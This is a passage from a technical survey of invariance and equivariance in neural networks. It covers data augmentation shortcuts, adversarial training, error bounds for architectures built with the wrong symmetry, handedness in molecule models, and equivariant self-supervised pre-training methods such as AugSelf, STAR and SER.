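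Augmentation can also increase the influence of backgrounds. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) compared ResNet-18s trained with and without crops and flips on Living17, a task derived from ImageNet. They trained many networks on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each training image affects the prediction for each test image. They then looked for groups of test images where the two kinds of network relied on different training images. One group showed spiders on webs, and another showed salamanders with yellow spots.

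The researchers tested whether the web and the spots mattered by overlaying these patterns faintly on other images. The web raised average confidence in "spider" by 11 points in networks trained with augmentation and by 1 point in those trained without it. Yellow dots raised confidence in "salamander" by 14 and 2 points, respectively. The likely reason is that some crops of a spider on its web contain only the web but are still labelled "spider". Augmentation also raised test accuracy from 81% to 89%, so accuracy alone didn't reveal the problem. However, the method searches for differences between networks, so these two examples of stronger shortcuts don't show that augmentation makes networks rely more on shortcuts overall.

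*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) planted an artificial cue in photographs of cats and dogs, at a different position for each class. Moving the cue at random made it harder to learn and could improve test accuracy, even when its positions in the two classes never overlapped. The effect depends on whether the augmentation disturbs the shortcut more or less than the core feature.

Some recent methods target the shortcut directly. *ForAug* (2025) cuts objects out of their photographs and places them on other backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the label and the object stays whole. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) takes a similar approach to chest X-rays in which pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was more common in one sex. A generative model produced one synthetic image for every real one, and the link between sex and disease was reversed in the synthetic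 set. Detection improved at every level of bias tested. Both methods require someone to identify the shortcut first.

### Training for robustness to small changes

Adversarial training can be seen as a form of augmentation. At every step, an algorithm looks for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and the network trains on the altered image with its original label. "Small" usually means within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original image, for instance with no pixel changed by more than $\varepsilon$.

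Training a network to keep the same prediction under all changes up to size $\varepsilon$ is valid only if none of those changes alters the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, defines $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into a member of another class. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the training teaches the network a wrong answer. If it's smaller, larger changes that don't affect the label may still fool the network.

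No value of $\varepsilon$ avoids both problems, because pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. By a common measure, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can be as small a change as adding imperceptible noise. A better measure would help, but it is hard to find. One that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would already solve the classification task, since we could label any image by looking up the nearest labelled example.

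Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a network that classifies handwritten digits. For 87% of the test digits, the network's answer was correct and mathematically guaranteed to stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Within that limit, they used an automatic procedure to make 100 digits look more like similar digits of other classes, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits.

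At least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones. The network's output matched the human labels on 63% of the automatic edits and 12% of the manual ones. The proof correctly guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same, including in cases where the answer should have changed.

More robust networks did worse on this test. On the automatically edited digits that people had relabelled, an ordinary ResNet-18 agreed with the people's labels 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a network designed for robustness, agreed 8% of the time. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training improved agreement, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

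Such networks still score well on the normal test set. Tramèr and colleagues say this is because MNIST is too tidy. Its digits are centred and straightened, so even a crude cue such as the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. Small changes to each pixel barely affect that cue, and relying on this shortcut has led to an invalid invariance.

Jacobsen and colleagues showed with their reversible classifier that networks can become too invariant without adversarial training. They blame cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which does not push a network to use all the features of a class once a few predict the label. They propose adding a second classifier that is trained to predict the label from the information the main network leaves unused. The main network is trained to make the second classifier fail, which moves information about the label into the part that determines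 the answer.

The same problem limits robustness scores on photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with network size and the amount of data in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. At the time, the best networks withstood attacks on just over 70% of images, and the trend suggested a ceiling near 90%. In a small study with images that had fooled their best network, they estimated that people would also level off near 90%. This is because some attacks produce images that no longer match their original labels, so a network could score 100% only by giving answers that people consider wrong.

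## What happens when a network is built with the wrong symmetry?

Augmentation and adversarial training push a network towards an invariance without guaranteeing it. A designer can guarantee it by restricting the architecture's parameters so that every setting gives an invariant function. If the invariance is invalid for the task, more training data can't correct the mistake.

For a picture with only two pixels, $x_1$ on the left and $x_2$ on the right, an ordinary linear unit computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. To make it invariant to a left-right flip, the designer forces the weights to be equal, so the unit computes $w(x_1+x_2)$. If the task is to say which side the bright pixel is on, this unit cannot learn it, because the pictures $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both give the output $w$, and training can only change the value of $w$.

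Larger networks tie their weights together in a similar way. In most designs the inner layers are equivariant, so their features turn with the picture, and a final sum or average makes the answer invariant. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, give the rule for a convolutional layer:

$$K(gy) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,K(y)\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g)^{-1}$$

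Here $K(y)$ is the matrix of filter weights at position $y$, and the matrices $\rho_{\text{in}}(g)$ and $\rho_{\text{out}}(g)$ describe how the transformation $g$ acts on the layer's input and output features. Once training has set the weights at $y$, the rule determines the weights at every position that $g$ can move $y$ to.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

The transformations in such a design form a group, which is a set that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each transformation, and any combination of its members. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, and so do rotations by 0 and 180 degrees alone. The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the group can turn it into. An invariant network gives the same answer for every input in an orbit.

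Whether this does harm depends on which members of the orbit occur in the data and what their correct answers are. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) classify every pair consisting of an input $x$ that occurs in the data and a transformation $g$. In the table, $p$ is the probability density of inputs and $f(x)$ is the correct answer. In the examples, $g$ is a half-turn that acts on the image of a digit but not on its label, so $g\,f(x) = f(x)$.

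| Type | Does $gx$ occur? | Correct answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes, $p(gx)>0$ | $f(gx)=g\,f(x)$ | A 0 is still a 0 |
| Incorrect | Yes, $p(gx)>0$ | $f(gx)\neq g\,f(x)$ | A 6 becomes a 9 |
| Extrinsic | No, $p(gx)=0$ | No comparison is possible | An upside-down 4 is not a digit |

A single network can therefore have all three types at once.

### The error that a wrong symmetry forces

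Wang, Zhu and colleagues use these definitions to calculate the lowest error an invariant classifier can reach. For an orbit $O$, they define the total dissent as the probability of the inputs whose correct label differs from the orbit's most probable label. With separate inputs instead of a continuous range, it is

$$k(O) = \min_y \sum_{z\in O} p(z)\,\mathbf{1}(f(z)\neq y),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Their theorem is that every invariant classifier $h$ has an error rate of at least the sum of $k(O)$ over all orbits.

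The proof is short. Group the errors by orbit:

$$\text{err}(h) = \sum_O \sum_{z\in O} p(z)\,\mathbf{1}(f(z)\neq h(z)).$$

Since $h$ is invariant, it assigns the same label $y$ to every point $z$ in an orbit $O$. The inner sum is therefore at least $k(O)$, its minimum over all $y$. A classifier that assigns each orbit its most probable label reaches the bound exactly, provided the network is otherwise flexible enough.

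Suppose the ten digits are equally common and each 6, turned upside down, becomes a 9 that is just as common. A network invariant to half-turns gives both images the same label, so it must get at least half of the 6s and 9s wrong. Together they make up 20% of the data, so the error is at least 10%. If 6s made up 15% of the data and 9s only 5%, the network could label all of them "6", and the minimum error would drop to 5%.

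Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by comparing an ordinary convolutional network with one invariant to quarter-turns and flips as well as half-turns.

| | All digits | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, ordinary network | 96.6% | 94.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 92.9% |
| Printed, invariant network | 92.5% | 63.1% | 76.2% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Printed, predicted ceiling | 90% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
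| Handwritten, ordinary network | 98.2% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Handwritten, invariant network | 96.2% | 93.7% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 95.0% |

The invariant network scored above the predicted ceiling on printed digits, probably because a turned 9 doesn't exactly match a 6 in some fonts. Handwritten 6s and turned 9s differ even more, and the network regained most of its lost accuracy on those digits. But the flips caused a new problem that a designer who considered only half-turns would have missed, since a flipped handwritten 2 can look like a 5.

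A similar bound applies when the network predicts numbers. An invariant network must give the same number for every input in an orbit, and the average of the correct values minimizes its squared error. Its mean squared error is therefore at least the variance of the correct values within each orbit, averaged over the orbits. The calculation for an equivariant network is the same once the transformation on each correct value is undone, at least when the transformations preserve lengths, as rotations do.

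Experimental results were very close to these bounds when the data met the assumptions. On randomly generated functions, the measured error was 1.002 times the theoretical minimum for invariant networks and 1.001 times for equivariant ones. In a simulated robot task, the network was built so that its actions flipped whenever the scene did. That is right for stacking blocks but wrong for sorting them, because the red cube always goes to the left. The theory gives a maximum success rate of 75% when half the tasks are sorting, and measured success stayed close to the predicted maximum as the proportion of sorting tasks changed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say their main limitation is that calculating the bound requires knowing how probable the inputs are.

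### A mismatched symmetry can still help

If a transformation never turns one real input into another, the total dissent is zero and the theorem predicts no unavoidable error. Such a symmetry is called extrinsic, and Wang, Park and colleagues found that building one into a network can even improve accuracy.

In the first experiment, a network was given two pictures of three coloured toy ducks and had to identify which of eight rotations had turned the ducks between the first picture and the second. When the camera is directly above, turning the scene is the same as turning the picture. But a tilted camera would never produce the view in a turned picture, which makes the symmetry extrinsic. Even then, a network invariant to turning the pictures beat an ordinary one of similar size, especially with little training data. The same was true for every other distortion that made the symmetry extrinsic.

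They also made an incorrect version by reversing the direction of rotation in the label whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Rotations of 0 and 180 degrees are their own reverse, so the invariant network could still get those two cases right. It could get only half of the other six right, for a maximum accuracy of $0.25+0.75\times0.5=62.5\%$. Its measured accuracy matched that limit, and the ordinary network did better.

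Adding rotated images to the ordinary network's training data helped almost as much as the invariant architecture in the extrinsic cases, and it also did harm in the incorrect case. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on guaranteeing exact invariance. It probably arises because learning to ignore image rotations helps a network learn the related rotations of the scene.

The advantage carried over to reinforcement learning, where an equivariant robot controller with a tilted camera outperformed all the alternatives on five tasks, including picking up blocks and opening drawers. Its performance fell as the camera moved away from overhead, most sharply between 30 and 15 degrees above the horizontal, while the ordinary network's performance stayed mostly the same. When the researchers reflected the camera images at random, the symmetry became incorrect and the equivariant controller could barely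 learn.

Extrinsic symmetry can still be harmful. Wang, Zhu and colleagues give an example with two classes of points arranged in two spirals at different heights. An ordinary network can separate the classes with a horizontal plane. A network that is invariant to height has to learn a boundary that follows the spirals, which is much harder. Perfect accuracy is still possible in principle, because no point lies directly above another. In their tests, the invariant network did worse as the share of such data increased.

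The same effect appeared in another robot sorting task, where the two sides of the workspace were slightly different shades of grey. Flipping a scene put the wrong shade on each side, which made the flipped scenes extrinsic. The ordinary network could tell left from right directly and succeeded 99.5% of the time, while the flip-equivariant network could only use the shades to tell them apart and succeeded 71.5%.

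The result seems to depend on which cue the symmetry removes. Turning the duck pictures was close to a real symmetry of the task, whereas ignoring height or the difference between left and right removed the easiest core feature. Wang, Zhu and colleagues leave to future work a general theory of when extrinsic symmetry helps.

### Does the network know that it is wrong?

An unavoidable error would be less dangerous if the network reported low confidence on the inputs concerned. Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, extended the theory to this question. They use the expected calibration error

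$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}_p\,|\text{Acc}_p - p|,$$

where $\text{Acc}_p$ is the accuracy on inputs for which the network reports confidence $p$.

A network with the wrong symmetry can still be well calibrated. If it answers "6" with 50% confidence on every 6 and 9 and is right half the time, it is perfectly calibrated on those digits. The theoretical bounds are also fairly loose. With two classes, the calibration error is at most $1-m$, where $m$ is the smallest unavoidable error among groups of inputs with the same confidence. A larger $m$ lowers this upper bound, but only because it rules out a network that is always right and reports zero confidence. In one worked example, the lower bound on calibration error is just 0.001.

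Experiments by Berman and colleagues provide evidence of harm. They reused the spirals but gave matching positions at the two heights different labels. When the symmetry was wrong for most of the data, calibration error reached 25%. They also warn that a network with too much symmetry can treat its own limitations as noise in the data, because inputs it cannot distinguish have different answers.

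A galaxy's shape doesn't depend on which way up its picture is, so rotational symmetry is correct for classifying galaxies. Networks invariant to finer rotations were more accurate, especially on sharper images, but their calibration error showed no consistent trend.

### Mirror-image molecules

Invariance to reflection can be incorrect in chemistry. Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, called enantiomers, which have the same atoms and bonds but, like a left and a right glove, cannot be rotated into each other. The two forms can act differently in the body because proteins are also handed. *GSF-χ* (Xie, Wang and Qiu, 2026) cites a finding that one form of thalidomide binds the protein cereblon about ten times as strongly as the other. *Field-based Molecule Generation* (Dumitrescu, Korpela and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 27% of the molecules in GEOM, a popular collection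 of drug-like molecules, have a handed arrangement of atoms.

Networks for molecules often take only the distances between atoms as input, because moving or rotating a molecule doesn't change it. Distances ignore both changes, but they ignore reflection too. If $R$ is the matrix of a reflection and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the positions of two atoms, then

$$\|Rx_i-Rx_j\| = \|R(x_i-x_j)\| = \|x_i-x_j\|.$$

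Reflecting a molecule in a mirror doesn't change the angles between its bonds, but it reverses the sign of a torsion angle, which measures the twist along a chain of four atoms.

If a property has the value $y$ for one mirror-image form of a molecule and $-y$ for the other, a reflection-invariant network does best by predicting 0 for both. By the regression bound, its mean squared error is at least $y^2$. The same invariance is valid for properties that both forms share, such as boiling point.

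In *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations*, Adams, Pattanaik and Coley (2021) tested four networks on labelling molecules as R or S, chemists' names for the two kinds of handedness. The data contained about 466,000 three-dimensional shapes of 78,000 molecules.

| Network | Geometric input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SchNet | Distances | 54.5% |
| DimeNet++ | Distances and bond angles | 65.7% |
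| SphereNet | Distances, bond angles and torsion angles | 98.2% |
| ChIRo | Distances, bond angles and torsion angles | 98.5% |

DimeNet++ cannot distinguish a shape from its mirror image, yet it scored 65.7%, above the expected limit of 50%. Weaver and Lupo Pasini (2025) conclude in *Chi-Geometry* that it used accidental correlations in the data, possibly involving composition, distances or angles. The 50% limit holds only if each shape and its exact mirror image are equally common. Molecules are flexible and a computer program generated their shapes, so the two forms may have differed in ways that DimeNet++ could detect. If so, an invalid invariance kept the network from using the core feature, and it learned a shortcut instead. On random structures designed to remove such correlations, DimeNet++ correctly labelled 51% of the R centres and 49% of the S centres.

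Weaver and Lupo Pasini also tested a network with no built-in symmetry, which received the raw positions of the atoms and could in principle have learned handedness. It got 58% of the R centres and 42% of the S centres right, no better than guessing. A network equivariant to reflection, and so sensitive to handedness, scored 95% and 99% when the neighbouring atoms determined the handedness, but did much worse when more distant atoms determined it.

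Adams and colleagues also tested tasks closer to practical chemistry. ChIRo was 72.0% accurate at ranking the two forms of a molecule by how well they fitted a simulated protein. A version without three-dimensional information scored 49.6%, as expected when the input is identical for both forms.

Some tasks need both invariance and sensitivity to reflection. A molecule's circular dichroism spectrum records how differently it absorbs left- and right-polarised light. In the mirror-image molecule, the peaks are in the same places but have opposite signs. Xie and colleagues run their encoder $F$ twice, once with the molecule's actual handedness $\chi$ and once with the opposite, and split the result:

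$$z^{+}=\tfrac12[F(\chi)+F(-\chi)], \qquad z^{-}=\tfrac12[F(\chi)-F(-\chi)].$$

The network predicts the number and position of the peaks from $z^+$, which reflection leaves unchanged, and uses $z^-$, which reflection reverses, to help predict their signs. This guarantees consistent predictions for the two forms, but makes them slightly less accurate when the training data include plenty of labels for both.

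### Learning or relaxing the symmetry

If the designer isn't sure of the symmetry, training can help to choose it. Augerino, a method from 2020, averages the network's output over random transformations of the input and learns how wide their range should be. The loss includes a reward for a wider range, because fitting the training data alone does little to favor invariance. With digits, the range of rotations can grow until turned 6s start to look like 9s and the extra errors outweigh the reward. Averaging requires several passes through the network for each input, and the designer still has to choose the kinds of transformation. Augerino also learns one range for the whole dataset, so it can't allow half-turns for 0s but not for 6s.

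Residual pathway priors, which Finzi and colleagues proposed in 2021, keep the symmetric architecture but give it a way out. Each layer adds the outputs of two branches:

$$h(x) = h_{\text{eq}}(x) + h_{\text{free}}(x).$$

The network has two branches, one exactly equivariant and one unconstrained. A penalty discourages large weights in the unconstrained branch, so the network uses it mainly where the data contradict the symmetry.

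*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) measured the benefit in simulated two- and three-dimensional systems. The researchers broke the rotational symmetry by adding an effect with a fixed direction. The exactly equivariant network's relative squared error rose from 0.0026 to 0.142 in two dimensions and from 0.0001 to 0.057 in three. With a weak penalty, the two-branch network's error stayed near 0.001 and 0.0001. A network with no built-in symmetry had higher errors, about 0.003 and 0.0006, so even a broken symmetry was useful as a starting assumption. But these errors are for conditions that the training data covered. As the paper's title indicates, exact equivariance extends what a network learns to orientations absent from training, a guarantee that is lost when a free branch is added.

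The free branch also requires more computation. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) notes that the additional parameters and training can become prohibitive when the equivariant layer is small. Some recent methods use the free branch only during training and gradually reduce its contribution to zero. The finished network is then exactly equivariant, so the unavoidable error returns if the symmetry is wrong.

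Another drawback is that the two branches duplicate parameters. For the two-pixel picture, the equivariant branch has one weight and the free branch has two, although two weights in total are enough for any linear function of two pixels. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) criticises this duplication and replaces the second branch with a penalty. In the two-pixel case, the average of the weights, $(w_1+w_2)/2$, is the part that respects the flip, and half their difference, $(w_1-w_2)/2$, is the part that breaks it. Penalising only the second part encourages the symmetry without enforcing it.

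These methods don't determine how much to relax each layer. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) learns this from the data by giving the free part of each layer an adjustable strength, though it still needs the additional terms. *Symmetry Fingerprinting with Geometric Learnable Invariants Transformers* (Smets, Bellaard and Wils, 2026) lets the designer list several possible symmetry groups. During training, the network becomes equivariant only to those that suit the data, and people can inspect which ones it adopted and how strongly.

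Inspecting an encoder before reusing it could reveal an unwanted invariance. For example, a network trained to predict boiling points could correctly learn to ignore reflection, but its representation would then be unsuitable for predicting how strongly each mirror-image form of a molecule binds to a protein.

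## Can pre-training keep the information that invariance removes?

Training without colour distortion keeps colour in the representation, but it also lets the encoder match crops by their colour histograms, a shortcut that SimCLR blocks by distorting colour. Joining the outputs of separately trained encoders avoids this trade-off, but requires running all of them on every image. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a single encoder on distorted views so that it still records what the distortion changed. The main ideas date from 2020 and 2021, and much of the recent work concerns where in the network to apply them.

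### A separate space for each augmentation

Xiao and colleagues give one encoder several projection heads, each with its own contrastive loss. In the first head's output space, all views of an image have to match, as usual. In the colour head's output space, two views of an image have to match if they received the same colour change, even if they differ in other ways, and they count as negatives if they received different colour changes. The colour head can't satisfy this loss unless the encoder's output contains colour information. A rotation head works the same way for rotation.

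Every protected augmentation requires another view of each image, so protecting colour and rotation takes four views instead of two. The results also depend on what is protected in a way that is hard to predict. Lee and colleagues list them for linear classifiers on 100 ImageNet categories, on bird species, and on flowers with ten examples per species:

| Protected | ImageNet categories | Birds | Flowers |
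|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary MoCo) | 81.0% | 36.7% | 77.3% |
| Colour | 81.1% | 40.1% | 77.6% |
| Rotation | 80.2% | 38.8% | 79.3% |
| Colour and rotation | 79.2% | 39.6% | 80.8% |

Protecting colour helped with birds but hardly at all with flowers, which are the standard example of a task that needs colour. Also protecting rotation helped with flowers but slightly lowered the score for birds.

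### Predicting the difference between two views

Lee and colleagues' own method, AugSelf, needs no additional views. Each augmentation has settings that the training program already knows. A crop has a centre, a height and a width, and colour jitter has four intensities, for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. AugSelf scales these numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and trains a small network to work out, from the representations of two views, how much their settings differ:

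$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + \lambda\sum_{k}\big\|\phi_k\big(f(v_1),f(v_2)\big)-\big(\omega_1^k-\omega_2^k\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ is the usual loss for matching views, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two views, and $\omega_1^k$ and $\omega_2^k$ are their settings for augmentation $k$, which is either cropping or colour jitter. The prediction network for that augmentation is $\phi_k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra task.

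If the encoder discarded colour completely, the prediction network could do no better than always guess a difference of zero. For an intensity drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average squared error would be 1/6, and the encoder could reduce it only by putting colour information into the representation. The two parts of the loss can coexist because the matching loss applies only to the projection head's output.

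Lee and colleagues tested this on SimSiam with a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10, a collection of small photographs. Adding crop prediction raised linear-probe accuracy on flowers from 59.2% to 62.1%, adding colour-change prediction raised it to 71.1%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. Without the matching loss, an encoder trained only to predict colour changes reached 54.4%, compared with 26.1% for an untrained network. Encoders trained only to predict flips or only to predict blur did worse on flowers than the untrained network, so predicting an augmentation doesn't always help.

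The encoder also retained information beyond the training task. One test reordered the red, green and blue channels of a photograph, and a linear probe had to identify which of the six possible orders had been used. AugSelf raised the probe's accuracy from 24.7% to 60.5%, although the encoder had never trained on reordered channels. It also reduced errors in locating birds within a picture by 27%. AugSelf limited the damage from an unsuitable augmentation too. Adding random rotation lowered SimSiam's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.7 points, but by only 0.4 points when AugSelf also predicted the rotation.

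With a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet categories, the gain on flowers was much smaller, from 88.1% to 90.7%. The method also works only with augmentations whose settings can be written as numbers, which rules out, for example, views produced by a generative model.

### Making the representation change predictably

AugSelf asks what happened between two views. Equivariant pre-training asks for the result of a known change, given the original image. Jeon, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning*, write the general form as

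$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{eq}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{eq}} = \ell\big(\phi(f(x),a),\; f(T(x;a))\big).$$

$T(x;a)$ is the image after an augmentation with settings $a$, and the network $\phi$ predicts the new representation from the old one and the settings. The function $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from the actual representation. Unlike the architectures in the previous section, which guarantee the symmetry, this loss only encourages it.

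The formula has a loophole. An encoder that ignores the augmentation satisfies it perfectly, because $\phi$ can simply return its input. A low $\mathcal{L}_{\text{eq}}$ therefore does not by itself show that the encoder has kept anything. Jeon and colleagues use a contrastive version that closes the loophole. For view $i$, with vector $z_i$ and predicted vector $\hat z_i$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,\hat z_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{s(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}.$$

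The sum runs over all other views in the batch, including the second view of the same image. If the encoder gave both views the same vector, the second view's term would be as large as possible and the loss would be high. The encoder therefore has to give the two views different vectors, and the difference has to be predictable from the settings.

EquiMod, an influential method from 2023, applies the two losses through separate projection heads. Jeon and colleagues argue that this is wasteful because the tasks overlap, so both heads have to learn the shared part. For example, a picture of the Moon's surface can look like a crater or a dome depending on where the viewer thinks the light comes from, so recognising the object helps to find the light and vice versa.

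Their October 2025 method, STAR, replaces the heads with a set of small networks called experts, $E_1,\dots,E_N$, and mixes their outputs differently for each task:

$$z^{\text{inv}}=\sum_k s_k^{\text{inv}}E_k(f(v)), \qquad z^{\text{eq}}=\sum_k s_k^{\text{eq}}E_k(f(v)).$$

A small router computes the weights $s_k$ for each view $v$, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. In training with eight experts, five came to serve mainly the invariance task, two mainly the equivariance task, and one both. Engineers discard the experts and routers after training, as they do with an ordinary projection head.

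Linear probes on encoders trained on STL-10 averaged 45.6% across 11 later tasks for SimCLR, 48.9% with AugSelf, 49.5% with EquiMod and 53.1% with STAR. The experts account for only part of STAR's gain over EquiMod, because STAR also uses a deeper prediction network and predicts the change in the vector instead of the whole new vector. These two modifications alone raised EquiMod to 51.0%. When the matching loss came from BYOL or SimSiam instead of SimCLR, STAR's lead over AugSelf shrank to about 0.7 points. Making the equivariance loss ten times as heavy lowered STAR's average to 48.9% and its accuracy on STL-10 itself from 86.7% to 82.6%.

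Jeon and colleagues trained only on STL-10 and on 100 ImageNet categories, so their results may not hold for other training data. In their experiments, the training set changed how two other methods compared. CARE, another method from 2023, which makes augmentations act as rotations of the representation, beat SimCLR by 3 points on the 11 tasks after training on STL-10 but trailed it by 11 after training on the ImageNet categories.

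### Restored colour as a new shortcut

Jeon and colleagues also looked at which flower photographs each encoder places closest together. With AugSelf and EquiMod, the nearest neighbours of a photograph were often flowers of the same colour but the wrong species. STAR's neighbours were usually the right species and still similar in colour. The evidence is a figure with a few example photographs, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

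The same encoders still beat SimCLR at classifying flowers in these experiments, where linear probes reached 68.5% with AugSelf and 67.1% with EquiMod, compared with 60.3% for SimCLR. The two tests use the same vectors differently. For example, a yellow daffodil might have a squared distance to a white daffodil of 0 for shape and 0.5 for colour, and to a yellow tulip of 0.3 for shape and 0 for colour. A nearest-neighbour search adds the two parts and returns the tulip, whereas a linear probe can learn from labelled examples to give colour less weight. The probe can therefore benefit from colour information that acts as a shortcut in the search.

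Linear classifiers can also fail when conditions change. In *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained encoders with several of these methods on the full ImageNet, using MoCo-v3 and a small vision transformer. They tested the encoders on ordinary photographs, drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, and photographs with added Gaussian noise.

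| Method | ImageNet | Sketches | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 | 68.4% | 17.7% | 39.2% |
| With AugSelf | 67.6% | 13.3% | 34.9% |
| With EquiMod (one more view) | 69.0% | 14.8% | 34.3% |

EquiMod improved accuracy on photographs but lowered it by almost three points on drawings. The classifier may have come to rely on the restored colour information, which is of little use for drawings because they have little colour. The lack of texture in drawings could also explain the loss, since the researchers did not vary colour separately. But the losses on noisy photographs also suggest that an encoder made sensitive to its augmentations can become sensitive to things it should ignore.

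### Moving equivariance to an earlier layer

Lee, Kim and colleagues trace part of the problem to the final layer, where most earlier methods impose both invariance and equivariance. Their method, Soft Equivariance Regularization (SER, March 2026), applies only the matching loss at the final layer and applies the equivariance loss much earlier in the network.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each, so its early layers hold a grid of vectors that corresponds to the picture. Turning the picture a quarter turn should turn the grid by the same amount. No network has to learn what the change does to the representation, since the program only has to move the vectors to their new places. Let $f_1$ be the first three of the transformer's 12 blocks, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be one image after the geometric changes $g_1$ and $g_2$. The loss is

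$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,d\big(\rho_g f_1(x_1),\,f_1(x_2)\big), \qquad g=g_2g_1^{-1}.$$

The change $g$ maps the first view to the second, $\rho_g$ rearranges the grid to match, and $d$ is a contrastive loss that compares the two grids patch by patch. For example, if $g_1$ is a quarter turn and $g_2$ is a half turn, then $g$ is a quarter turn.

The permitted changes are quarter turns, horizontal flips and rescaling. Crops are excluded because they irreversibly remove part of the picture. SER therefore sets aside 1% of each batch, about 20 of 2,048 images, for views without crops, and applies the equivariance loss only to those. SER still uses colour jitter, but the loss does not require the representation to record it.

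Lee, Kim and colleagues moved the equivariance loss towards the output to demonstrate the conflict between the two aims. The scores in the next table measure equivariance at the final layer, and a score of 1 would mean exact equivariance.

| Equivariance loss applied after | ImageNet accuracy | Score for rotation | Score for flips | Score for scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block (MoCo-v3) | 68.44% | 0.804 | 0.870 | 0.945 |
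| Block 3 | 69.28% | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.945 |
| Block 9 | 68.72% | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.957 |
| Block 12 | 68.18% | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.957 |

Placing the loss closer to the output makes the final layer more equivariant but less accurate at classifying objects. With the loss after the last block, accuracy is below that of plain MoCo-v3. Moving the loss to block 3 also helped the older methods, raising EquiMod from 68.95% to 69.51% and AugSelf from 67.55% to 68.23%, although AugSelf was still slightly less accurate than training with no extra loss.

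Later layers can retain geometric information even when the loss is applied at an early layer. A probe on SER's final layer identified an image's rotation with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for AugSelf, which had not been trained on rotation.

SER raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.84 points, but a control with the same uncropped views and no equivariance loss gained 0.38 points, so the loss itself accounts for a little over half of the gain. Using 2% of the batch instead of 1% lowered accuracy to 68.30%, below plain MoCo-v3, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of SER as stable across a reasonable range of settings. The gains with other matching losses were smaller, at 0.26 points for DINO and 0.68 for Barlow Twins.

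SER also raised average accuracy on corrupted photographs from 39.5% to 40.6%, and from 63.9% to 65.1% on a companion benchmark that adds shifts, tilts and rotations to the noise and blur. The improvement was similar for rotation (1.2 points) and Gaussian noise (1.1 points). This looks more like the result of a generally better encoder than of preserved geometry, which should have helped most with geometric changes.

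Object detection tests more directly whether position survives, because the system has to draw a box around each object. With the encoder frozen, the standard detection score on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, rose from 22.5 with MoCo-v3 to 24.2 with SER. It fell to 19.7 with AugSelf, which had succeeded at locating birds in the smaller experiments. Lee, Kim and colleagues report their control only for ImageNet, so it is unknown how much of the detection gain comes from the equivariance loss.

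SER needs just 0.8% more computation than MoCo-v3. Its main limitation is scope. Turning or flipping an image has an obvious effect on a grid of patches, but changing its hue does not, so SER does nothing specific to preserve colour. According to the paper, it would also be hard to extend SER to text, audio or graphs.

### Learning from natural pairs

Augmentations can only imitate changes that somebody knows how to program, and some imitations are poor. Brightening every pixel, for example, doesn't reproduce the effect of walking from a room into daylight. Zhang and colleagues instead start from natural pairs, such as two moments of a video or two photographs of the same person. These pairs differ in realistic ways, but the differences are unlabeled. An encoder trained only to give both images the same vector will tend to discard whatever differs between them, including the speed of a car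 or a person's expression.

Their method, AdaSSL, from February 2026, adds a hidden variable $r$ that stands for the difference. During training, one small network infers $r$ from both images, and another uses $r$ to edit the first image's representation until it resembles the second's. The encoder can then keep the car's speed, because $r$ accounts for the change in speed. The loss is

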